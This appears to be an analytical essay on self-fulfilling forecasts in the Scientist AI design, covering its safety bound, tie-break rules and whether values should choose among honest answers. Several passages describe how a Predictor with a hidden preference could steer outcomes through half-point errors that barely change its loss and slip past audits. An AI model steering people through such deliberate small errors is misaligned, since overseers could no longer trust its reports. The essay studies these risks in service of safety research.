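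Bengio and colleagues concede two limits. One, as already noted, is that an invariant Predictor can still hold the marker at zero. It could also push the marker away from zero and hold it near either 100 or −100. After 10,000 turns, the marker would be within 3 places of one of those points more than 95 percent of the time, with each side equally likely. A stock-market forecaster that behaved like this would reliably cause either a boom or a crash, without favouring one of them.

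The protection is also limited because it depends on how many such symmetries the world has, and on whether people can state the swapped events as questions. Bengio and colleagues do not analyse this, but they give a favourable case, in which the marker moves around a circle from a random starting place chosen after deployment. All places on the circle are then alike, so an invariant Predictor cannot drive the marker to a particular one, though it could still keep the marker moving around the circle in one direction.

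The founder's situation has no such symmetry, because the prior gives her a 40 percent chance of success and a 60 percent chance of failure if the system stays silent. Mathematically, one can still swap individual random events in her future, but this turns "the startup succeeds" into an event too complicated for anyone to ask about. Consequence-invariance therefore seems to place no useful limit on whether the system tells her 10 or 90 percent.

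### Expectations about the system's own answers

The argument about the marker assumed that the prior treats all announcements alike. In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues consider a prior that puts all its probability on one particular set of self-consistent forecasts. The posterior then reproduces those forecasts and counts as invariant, even if the forecasts steer the marker to 100. They conclude that any definition of invariance that the posterior satisfies must depend on the prior.

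The Predictor's prior over the system's own answers can thus act as a hidden tie-break rule. Suppose the Scaffold queries the Predictor for the founder's chance of success without specifying what the system will announce. The Predictor then has to average over the possible announcements, weighted by this prior. The table shows the results using Heitzig's curve.

| What the Predictor expects the system to announce | Its estimate of her chance | Her chance if the system releases that estimate |
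|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 percent | 31 percent |
| Any figure from 0 to 100 percent, all equally likely | 46 percent | 37 percent |
| 10 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| 90 percent | 90 percent | 90 percent |

In the last two rows, the expectation is self-fulfilling. Such expectations could also pass from one version of the system to the next. If the old Scaffold usually released the most optimistic candidate, and developers added records of its answers to the training data, the next Predictor would learn to expect optimistic answers.

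The fixed-point equation specifies the announcement, which removes this dependence for that answer but not for others. The founder's success in five years may depend on forecasts that her investors will read next year. So the curve that the Scaffold works from still reflects the Predictor's predictions of what the system will announce later.

The paper's definitions are also inconsistent about which estimate the system releases. In Bengio and colleagues' definition of an answer's risk, q is a figure that the Scaffold has chosen because it is at least roughly self-consistent. In their definition of the guarded Predictor, which their safety theorem covers, q is just Q(y | x), the estimate with no announcement specified. This may be a slip of notation, since they clearly give the choice to the Scaffold elsewhere. Taken literally, though, the theorem covers a system that might tell the founder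 46 percent and be nine points too high, but not a system that chooses among 10, 80 and 90 percent.

The theorem's algebra would also work with the self-consistent figure in its place. But whether a Predictor is dangerous would then depend partly on the Scaffold's tie-break rule, so the argument that dangerous Predictors are rare would have to account for that rule.

### The safety bound

The theorem concerns how likely training is to produce a Predictor that causes serious harm despite the Guardrail. People must first specify the harmful event. A Predictor counts as *dangerous* if releasing its guarded answers, over the whole deployment, raises the odds of that event by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. The bound is

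P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both factors compare Predictors that have about the same training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, at any level of loss, among untrained networks with random weights. C_bad is the most that training multiplies the dangerous share at any level of loss. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were a thousand, training would produce a dangerous Predictor at most one time in a million.

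After training, the dangerous share at each level of loss is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all levels is too, which proves the theorem. The theorem would hold even if C_bad were a trillion, but the bound would then be too loose to be useful.

The argument therefore depends on both factors being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are but do not prove it, and say that neither can be calculated directly in practice. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise presents the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, with no absolute guarantee. Researchers could disprove a claim that R_shell is tiny by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any would not prove the claim. The networks that matter most are those that predict well, and these are the hardest to sample because networks with random weights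 almost never do.

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Guardrail that watches over a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 healthy users severely, the chatbot might need the Guardrail to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of them. If 1 percent of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be

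0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. For neural networks, independence seems unlikely, because a single misconception can cause thousands of mistakes. If one Predictor in ten thousand wrongly treated flattery of distressed users as harmless, and this was enough to let the harmful messages through, R_shell would be at least 10^−4. They acknowledge that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, but they expect it to conflict with other things the Predictor has learned and expect training to penalise the inconsistency.

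The case for a small C_bad rests on consequence-invariance. If nothing in training rewards harmful outcomes, dangerous Predictors should become more common only by accident. But *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that best predicts the data may itself be a consequentialist (a system that chooses its outputs for their results), because such systems are more general than collections of simple rules. A reader replied that developers build predictors by fitting them to past observations, not by taking an existing agent and ordering it to predict.

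That reply describes how developers train the model but doesn't settle what kind of model fits best. A stronger answer from Bengio and colleagues is that even a hidden consequentialist would need a sustained pattern of errors to get harmful answers past the Guardrail, and training penalises errors.

### Steering with little or no error

Even if the Predictor matches the ideal posterior perfectly, the Scaffold can use a bad tie-break rule to choose among honest answers. Bengio and colleagues therefore need a separate assumption that the guarded answers of the ideal posterior are safe when taken together.

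This can fail even if every answer passes the Guardrail. If a thousand answers each raised the odds of a disaster by 1 percent, together they would multiply the odds by about 21,000, turning a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 2 percent. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a system could work within a total risk budget, but they leave the details to future work.

A Predictor can also affect which candidates the Scaffold finds. Suppose its estimates of the founder's chance are half a percentage point too low after every announcement. The Scaffold then finds only one candidate, at about 9 percent. Once the system releases it, her true chance is just under 10 percent, so the forecast looks very accurate. Under squared error, each of these estimates adds only 0.000025 to the Predictor's expected loss. A Predictor with a hidden preference for failure could take away her 90 percent chance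 while barely worsening its score.

The argument from coordination still offers some protection here. To bring about particular results on twenty such questions, a Predictor would have to make a suitable small error on each. If its errors were equally likely to favour either result, this would happen by chance only about once in a million times. The argument is therefore reassuring about steering towards a distant goal through many answers, but much less so about a single question on which a great deal depends.

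A preference like this might also escape an audit. The design makes the Predictor reason through explicit statements in ordinary language, which auditors can check. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio acknowledged that the network could hold other beliefs that are not in natural language, but said it would still answer natural-language questions honestly. Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. They think a hidden optimiser would have to show up either in the Predictor's explanations or in a coherent pattern of errors, but a shift of half a point on a handful of questions would be easy to miss in both.

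Bengio and colleagues write that the Predictor "has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about". In its announcement, LawZero claims only that the system receives no incentive to influence what happens next. The mathematics supports this narrower claim more directly, because it describes what training rewards. Whether the finished network has a stake is a separate question, which the bound settles only if both of its factors are small.

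### Objections to the design

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* criticises an earlier harm bound by Bengio and others because the bound holds only if the true theory of the world is among those the system considers. Anyone who knew enough about the world to check this condition would not need the guarantee.

The newer paper also assumes that a correct causal model is available. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that ordinary language, mathematics and computer code can together express any known scientific model. The algebra of the new bound does not use the assumption, but the definition of danger still relies on it, because harm is measured by the ideal posterior's estimates rather than by what actually happens. If that posterior is wrong about how a crowd reacts to forecasts, a Predictor could count as safe and still start a bank run.

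The same critique points out that no theorem about training can stop somebody from adding a scaffold that gives the system goals. LawZero accepts that its argument does not cover deliberate misuse or more capable agents built on top of the Predictor. The requirement for explicit, audited tie-break rules has the same weakness, because it works only if whoever runs the system follows it.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system cannot learn what causes what from passively observed data alone, and must also either act in the world or start from causal assumptions. A reader replied that such assumptions are easy to find, since causes generally come before effects and people are usually right when they talk about causes. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the Predictor could learn from records of what any agent did and what followed, without acting itself.

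The objection is stronger for reaction functions. Before the system's first release, nobody has reacted to its forecasts, so there are no records of such reactions to learn from. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases in which a forecast affects the outcome, and adding those outcomes to the training data. What the system learns from these cases may not apply to how a founder's investors would react. Fornasiere and colleagues say that accurately answering "what if you announced this?" remains an open problem.

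Bengio described two kinds of experiment in the interview. In one, researchers would train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, they would retrain larger existing models towards the new objective, which is cheaper but gives up the mathematical guarantees. He wants to measure honesty, deception and general ability. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* still described the system as one that researchers were building.

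Neither experiment, as he described it, would test how the system handles a question with several honest answers. Researchers could test this by training several Predictors on the same data from different random starting weights and asking each for the founder's whole curve. If some curves gave the Scaffold three candidates and others gave it only one, accidents of training would still determine what she hears.

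## Whether values should decide between honest answers

If audited code can truthfully answer the founder with either 10 or 90 percent, it seems odd not to ask which answer would be better for her. Under one proposal, the system first applies a test of honesty, discarding every answer that would be inaccurate once announced. It then uses values to rank the remaining answers and gives the best one.

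In symbols, let V(p) be the average value of what would follow if the system announced p. The system then announces

the p with the highest V(p), among those where g(p) = p

The order of the steps matters. If the system applied its values first, and those values favored only the founder's success, it would answer 100 percent, because that false answer gives her a 95 percent chance of succeeding. With honesty first, it answers 90 percent and she has a 90 percent chance. Honesty lowers her chance by five percentage points, but it lets her and her investors take the system's figures at face value.

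When only one answer is honest, there is no choice to make based on values. A pollster whose only honest forecast is 78 percent must publish 78 percent, whichever politician the pollster's employer supports.

### The version in the Scientist AI design

Bengio and colleagues require explicit, audited criteria for every choice the Scaffold makes, including the choice among self-consistent answers. They accept criteria such as the training objective, calibration on the training data, fixed test suites, how closely an answer meets the self-consistency condition, and the Predictor's estimates of harm.

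Most of these don't distinguish between the founder's three candidates. The first three measure how good the Predictor is in general. 10, 80 and 90 percent all get a perfect score on the fourth, so any difference between their scores would come from rounding. Only the estimates of harm give the Scaffold a substantial reason to prefer one candidate.

To use them, somebody must first name a harmful event. Suppose it is the startup's failure. The odds of failure are 3 to 2 if the system stays silent, 9 to 1 if it announces 10 percent, 1 to 4 if it announces 80 percent, and 1 to 9 if it announces 90 percent. The Scaffold therefore chooses 90 percent, and the Guardrail lets this answer through because it makes failure less likely than silence does. If 10 percent had been the only candidate, releasing it would have multiplied the odds of failure by six, so a cautious Guardrail would have withheld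 it.

This is steering, since the code selects an answer for the outcome it brings about. Bengio and colleagues accept that their Guardrail is sensitive to consequences by design. They argue that choosing the safer candidate fits their framework because the choice happens in code that people can read, not inside the Predictor. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that the Predictor can forecast whether an action would violate a moral principle but does not care about the principle. The values have to come from the people who design the system.

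### Neutral rules still have effects

Heitzig would rather not use values to choose between honest answers, and offers his set-valued answers as an alternative. He distinguishes three things "unbiased" could mean. A rule could leave the system nothing to select, treat high and low probabilities alike, or include every self-consistent answer.

None of these meanings of "unbiased" concerns what happens to the people who ask. Heitzig's smallest interval is unbiased in the first two senses, yet it lowers the founder's chance from 40 to 22 percent. Every rule for choosing an answer leads to some future, even if the rule doesn't take the future into account.

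The question about nuclear war shows how much this can matter. Suppose, although there is no evidence for this, that forecasts of 0.1 and 80 percent would each prove accurate if announced, and that there is a third, unstable candidate at 30 percent. A system that picked one of the three at random would cause a war about 37 percent of the time. A system that picked the candidate closest to even odds would announce 30 percent. Having no preference between war and peace would be a poor defence of either system.

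Ordinary cases support the same conclusion. King and Mertens discuss credit scores, which can create the financial trouble they are meant to measure, because a borrower with a bad score pays more interest and so is more likely to default. Suppose a lender could put someone's risk of default at either 5 or 40 percent and be accurate either way, because the interest rate would depend on the estimate. Accuracy would then be no reason to choose 40 percent, and the borrower would have a strong reason to want 5.

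King and Mertens also describe how responsibility tends to disappear in such cases. Neither the forecaster nor the person who used the forecast intended to cause anything. Asked to justify the outcome, she says she was only predicting, and he says he was only relying on her forecast. With a written rule for choosing the less harmful forecast, at least somebody is responsible for the choice and can be asked to defend it.

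A harm-based rule is also most reliable when the candidate answers differ most in the harm they risk. The odds of war are about 4,000 times higher after a forecast of 80 percent than after one of 0.1 percent, so the Scaffold would rank those two answers wrongly only if the Predictor misjudged the odds enormously. The odds of failure differ by a factor of only 2.25 between the founder's two optimistic candidates, so a modest error could reverse their ranking, but that mistake would also matter much less. A search that starts from silence lacks this protection, because a small error near an unstable candidate can send it to the worst answer available.

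### Someone has to define harm

The founder's case looked easy because the harmful event was her failure. Suppose the designers are more worried about investors, and define harm as investors losing more than £1 million on her company. After a forecast of 10 percent, investors put in £200,000, so they can't lose that much. After a forecast of 90 percent, they put in £5 million and lose it one time in ten. The least harmful answer is now 10 percent, which leaves the company with a 90 percent chance of failing, even though the honest answers and the reaction function are the same as before and only the definition of harm has changed.

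The second definition also leaves out the value of success. If a successful company would bring £20 million to everyone concerned, the expected gain after the investment is £13 million with the optimistic forecast and £1.8 million with the pessimistic one. Under a rule that ranked overall outcomes, the AI would answer 90 percent. But the designers of such a rule would have to put a value on everything the forecast affects, including the founder's rivals and their employees, while the designers of a harm rule need only describe what to avoid.

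Even a sensible description can go wrong if it relies on what people record. In an example from King and Mertens, a police captain sends extra patrols wherever software predicts a lot of crime. The extra officers make more arrests and file more reports, so recorded crime rises there even if people behave as before. A forecast of little crime could also come true, because fewer officers would be there to record any. If the designers defined harm as a high rate of recorded crime, the system would choose the forecast of little crime for one district after another. Each forecast would be accurate, but people would be robbed at least as often as before.

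Bengio and colleagues concede that the right definition of harm is "an important and very difficult normative question", and that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. Their best reply is that a tie-break rule can use a much less robust definition, because it only compares a few answers that have already passed a test of honesty rather than searching for the best possible world. A definition too crude for governing a country may still be good enough to rank a forecast of peace above a forecast of war.

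Bengio told 80,000 Hours that harm is essentially impossible to define formally wherever people and society are involved. The Predictor would work from a description in ordinary language. If that description had several plausible readings, the Predictor's estimates would become less certain and the Guardrail would probably reject the request. Heitzig suggests making this caution more exact by giving the estimate of harm as a range. The system could then release an answer, withhold it, or refer it to people, depending on the top of the range.

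This handles vague definitions better than wrong ones. "A high rate of recorded crime" is clear even if it is the wrong measure, so the Predictor would have no reason to hesitate. Hudson sees an advantage in scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, because they don't require anyone to state preferences over every outcome, which is famously difficult. Ranking three forecasts is easier, but the difficulty returns if the same ranking has to serve for millions of questions that the people who wrote it never saw.

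It also matters who writes those values. Bengio thinks society should decide how much risk to accept, and he worries at least as much about a small group using AI to take power as about losing control of AI. In his election example, where either politician would win if the system named them, a rule that ranked overall outcomes would determine who governs. The result might even be the better government by most people's standards, but voters would have lost the decision the election was supposed to give them.

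### How much a harm rule can optimise

Giving the system an objective brings back a danger that the oracle design was meant to avoid. A system that searches for the answer with the lowest estimated harm will tend to find answers whose harm it has underestimated. Bengio describes a similar problem, in which a separately trained agent learns to find the gaps in a guardrail.

This effect grows with the number of options the system compares. Suppose several answers are equally harmful, and the Predictor's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one percentage point. On average, the lowest of three estimates will be too low by about 0.85 points, and the lowest of a hundred by about 2.5 points. Choosing among the founder's three numbers is therefore mild optimisation, but choosing among thousands of differently worded explanations of each number would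 be much stronger. So a harm rule is safer if it ranks only the numbers and leaves the wording to a fixed template.

Looser standards of honesty also widen the choice. In the inflation example with a slope of 0.9, the only exact answer is 20 percent, but a one-point tolerance allows any answer from 10 to 30 percent. The true chance of high inflation is 11 percent if the system announces 10 and 29 percent if it announces 30, so the tolerance lets the system move that chance by 18 points.

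The remedy is to find the exact solutions of the estimated reaction function first, then use values to rank only those. Auditors can still allow a margin of error when they compare forecasts with events, but the code should not choose among all the answers within that margin. This works only to the extent that the estimated function is accurate, and Bengio and colleagues let the Scaffold release an approximate solution. Where no exact solution exists, they would need to specify whether to rank approximate solutions first by closeness or by harm.

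The effects of many small choices can also add up, and a harm rule makes this more likely because it pushes every answer in the same direction. An AI with a rule that treats failure as harm will give every founder the most optimistic answer it honestly can, whereas accidental tie-breaks might favour some founders and disappoint others.

Suppose a thousand founders ask for forecasts, and investors have enough money for two hundred startups. A forecast of 90 percent might be honest for any one startup if the others get low forecasts, but it can't be honest for all of them. The system would have to solve for all thousand answers together, so that each forecast stayed accurate after investors had seen the rest. There could be a huge number of honest combinations, each leading investors to fund a different two hundred companies. A rule meant for choosing between three numbers would then determine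 how capital is allocated across an economy.

The total risk budget that Bengio and colleagues suggest would help with a shared danger such as a financial crash. It would not settle which founders should get the money, because every combination may be equally dangerous.

### When readers know that somebody chose

So far the readers have reacted only to a number. If they learn that the system picked the number for its effects, they may react differently, and the better answer may no longer be available.

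According to King and Mertens, people can deliberately make a prediction come true while others mistake it for an ordinary forecast. But they think it no longer works as a genuine prediction if everyone knows it is only a means of bringing about what it predicts. The philosopher Carissa Véliz makes a related point in an interview with Lawfare. Some sentences act on the world instead of describing it, as when an official marries two people, and Véliz thinks many predictions that sound like descriptions are "actually veiled commands".

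This is a fair description of what a values-based oracle does, but it does not show that the oracle must fail once people understand it. Some players in Arifovic and Jiang's bank-run game kept following forecasts they knew were random. People can use a public forecast to coordinate without thinking that it reflects a fact settled in advance.

A reader who trusts the system's honesty also has no reason to discount its figure. If 90 percent survived the first step, it is the founder's true chance given how people will respond, whatever made the system prefer it. However, this depends on readers trusting that everyone else trusts the figure too. Some investors will surely suspect a forecaster that admits to favouring good news, and a few doubters are enough to rule out the optimistic answers for the founder. An honest system must include their suspicion in its reaction function, so publishing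 its rule may leave it with only the pessimistic answer.

People can also infer more from an answer when they know the rule for choosing it. If governments know that the system always gives the lowest honest chance of war, they can infer from a forecast of 80 percent that no lower forecast would have proved accurate. That is more frightening than the number alone, and it might raise the chance of war further.

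A forecast of 0.1 percent has the opposite problem. It could lead both governments to think that peace is secure, when it depends on their believing the forecast. A false alarm could destroy that peace if they trusted the alarm enough, and they might have neglected the emergency telephone lines they would then need. The forecast is true, but leaving out the alternative gives a false impression of how safe they are.

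Announcing the alternative alongside the forecast might cause the alarm the system was meant to avoid. The operator can instead publish the rule before anyone asks a question, show the rejected answers to independent auditors straight away, and publish them once the event is over. The US Federal Reserve similarly releases full transcripts of its policy meetings after about five years. Delayed disclosure makes the operator answerable, but it gives readers the missing information too late to use. The delay seems easier to justify for a possible war than for a founder deciding whether to mortgage her house.

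An operator who says nothing about the rule has a weaker defence. King and Mertens use the term "agency laundering" for cases where someone deliberately brings about an outcome through a prediction and then denies their part in it. A company that ranks forecasts by their effects and then tells the public that its system merely predicts would be doing this, even if every forecast were accurate.

### Success hides mistakes

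Even a well-run system would find it hard to learn whether its values were leading it astray, because a forecast that fulfils itself gives no error signal. King and Mertens give the example of a software fault that makes crime predictions essentially random. A captain who sends extra patrols to the predicted areas still sees crime figures that broadly agree with the forecasts. A second captain, who changes only which officers patrol those areas and not how many, sees no such agreement and realises that something is wrong.

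Having the system choose the answer that leads to the better future does not fix this. Its accuracy record would be excellent whether it told founders 90 percent or 10 percent, so nobody can tell from that record whether it ranked the two futures correctly.

King and Mertens add that this kind of success reinforces itself. People see that the forecasts came true and trust the next ones more, even though the forecasts came true because people had acted on them. The power of an oracle that selects by values can therefore grow without any new decision to extend it. Since growing trust can create new candidates, a rule written for a few unusual questions may gradually apply to many.

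Controlled comparisons offer some protection. King and Mertens note that a study can reveal self-fulfilling predictions if it includes a control group for whom nobody uses the prediction. An operator could withhold answers from a random share of founders and compare their results with the others' to see whether the system's answers help founders more than no answer does. This wouldn't work for a war, which has no control group, or for a bank whose depositors all read the same newspaper, because they would all see the prediction.

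### Central banks and doctors

King and Mertens leave finance and economics aside because those fields already account for the effects of predictions. Central banks, for example, forecast inflation knowing that firms and workers will read the forecast before they set prices and negotiate wages, and they openly aim for a particular rate. If people believed a central bank completely, any of many forecasts could come true, and the bank would give the one that matched its target.

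This arrangement is tolerable partly because the forecaster does not choose the values alone and must answer for bad outcomes. In Britain, the government publicly sets the Bank of England's inflation target at 2 percent. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor must write a public letter explaining why.

A central bank can also go beyond choosing a forecast. In the summer of 2012, investors feared that Spain and Italy might default or leave the euro, so they demanded high interest rates, which made default more likely. If investors had been confident, rates would have been lower and the debts easier to service. Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, said that the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and added, "believe me, it will be enough." Interest rates fell. That September the bank announced a programme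 for buying government bonds, and the crisis eased without the bank buying any under it.

Draghi was open about the future he wanted, which suggests that a self-fulfilling statement can work on people who understand it. But his statement was partly a promise, and investors knew that the bank could create money and buy bonds if they doubted him. An oracle that only answers questions can't make such a promise, so doubts that a central bank could overcome may stop the oracle's favourable forecast from coming true.

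The history of medicine is a reason to be wary of choosing answers for people's own good. For much of the twentieth century, many doctors kept cancer diagnoses from their patients because they thought the news would do harm. Most of the profession has since rejected this practice, largely because patients have their own plans and values and need the truth to act on them.

The coma patient with honest prognoses of 0 and 5 percent raises the same difficulty. A system that counts death as the harm would report 5 percent, and the hospital would continue treatment. But King and Mertens point out that a "poor outcome" can mean either death or a severe disorder of consciousness, and that a medical team may withdraw life support to avoid an outcome the patient would have considered worse than death. A system that ranked the two forecasts by survival would overrule the wishes of some of these patients.

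Here the system does not need to choose, because conditional forecasts let the doctor and family apply the patient's values themselves. Letting the system choose is easier to defend when no reader can make the choice alone, as in a bank run or a confrontation between two governments.

### Seven rules compared

The table applies seven rules to the founder's question and the war question. The founder's figures come from Heitzig's model. For war, the table keeps the invented candidates of 0.1, 30 and 80 percent, and also assumes that the chance of war would be 0.2 percent if the system said nothing.

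| Rule | Her chance of success | Chance of war | Who decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a candidate at random | 60 percent on average | 37 percent on average | Nobody | Disastrous answers are as likely as good ones |
| Search from the no-answer baseline | 10 percent | 0.1 percent | Whoever defines silence | A bad starting point leads to a bad answer |
| Report the smallest interval | 22 percent | Between 0.1 and 0.2 percent | Whoever designs the rule and defines silence | The answer may be vague and worse than silence |
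| List every candidate for the reader | 41 percent | Unknown | The readers | A crowd may not manage to agree on the good one |
| Give the least harmful candidate | 90 percent, or 10 if harm means large losses for investors | 0.1 percent | Whoever defines harm | One bad definition can affect many answers |
| Give the candidate with the best overall outcome | Probably 90 percent | 0.1 percent | Whoever values all the outcomes | The system may make political choices |
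| Give no answer | 40 percent | 0.2 percent | Whoever would have decided without the system | People lose information, and silence may alarm them |

Five of the seven rules look safe on the war question, but three of them depend on what refusing to answer would do, so this result doesn't show that values are unnecessary. Suppose the question comes up during a crisis, and refusing to answer would frighten both governments enough to raise the chance of war to 35 percent. This is above the unstable candidate, so a search from the baseline now ends at 80 percent. The smallest interval now runs from 35 to 80 percent, and the chance of war after the system announces it must lie in that range, while refusing to answer gives 35 percent.

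If 0.1 percent would still come true once announced, the only rules in the table that would still reliably choose it are those that rank by harm or by overall outcome. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their Guardrail assumes silence is the cautious option, and that situations where silence is risky need separate analysis. A crisis of this kind is one of those situations.

A list is appealing because it leaves the decision to the readers, but it suits the founder better than the two governments. If she alone sees the list, she can decide what to tell her investors, although she will then be choosing a forecast for its effect on them. Two hostile governments that see the same list can't jointly pick the peaceful forecast. Each has to guess which forecast the other will act on, and seeing 80 percent on the list may be enough to make both prepare for war.

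Honesty may also prevent the system from giving the most useful warning. Suppose a forecast of 50 percent would shock both governments into talks and cut the chance of war to 0.01 percent. That forecast would be false, so the system would have to give the honest forecast of 0.1 percent, even though war would then be more likely. A clearly labelled counterfactual answer, like the warning about the dam, might still prompt the talks without weakening the standard for ordinary forecasts.

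The founder's question is a reason to give values a smaller role. People can reasonably disagree about whether her success matters more than her investors' losses, and she can get conditional forecasts for at least some of her own decisions. A system that chose 90 percent for her sake might help her, or it might lead her investors to take a risk they would otherwise have avoided. A published rule that is neutral on startups, or a private list, would leave more of that judgement to the people who bear the consequences.

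The case for letting values decide is therefore strongest when nearly everyone would agree which outcome is worse, the answers' outcomes differ greatly, and no reader can choose the outcome alone. A war or a bank run may meet all three conditions. An election fails the first, so a system that could make either politician win should decline to name one, provided that declining does not favour either of them.

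Somebody must still decide which questions meet these conditions, and that decision can be abused in the same way as the ranking. A government might classify a forecast of its defeat as a threat to public order. If the designers write a short list of catastrophes in advance and require public approval to extend it, an auditor can at least check whether the list covered a given question.
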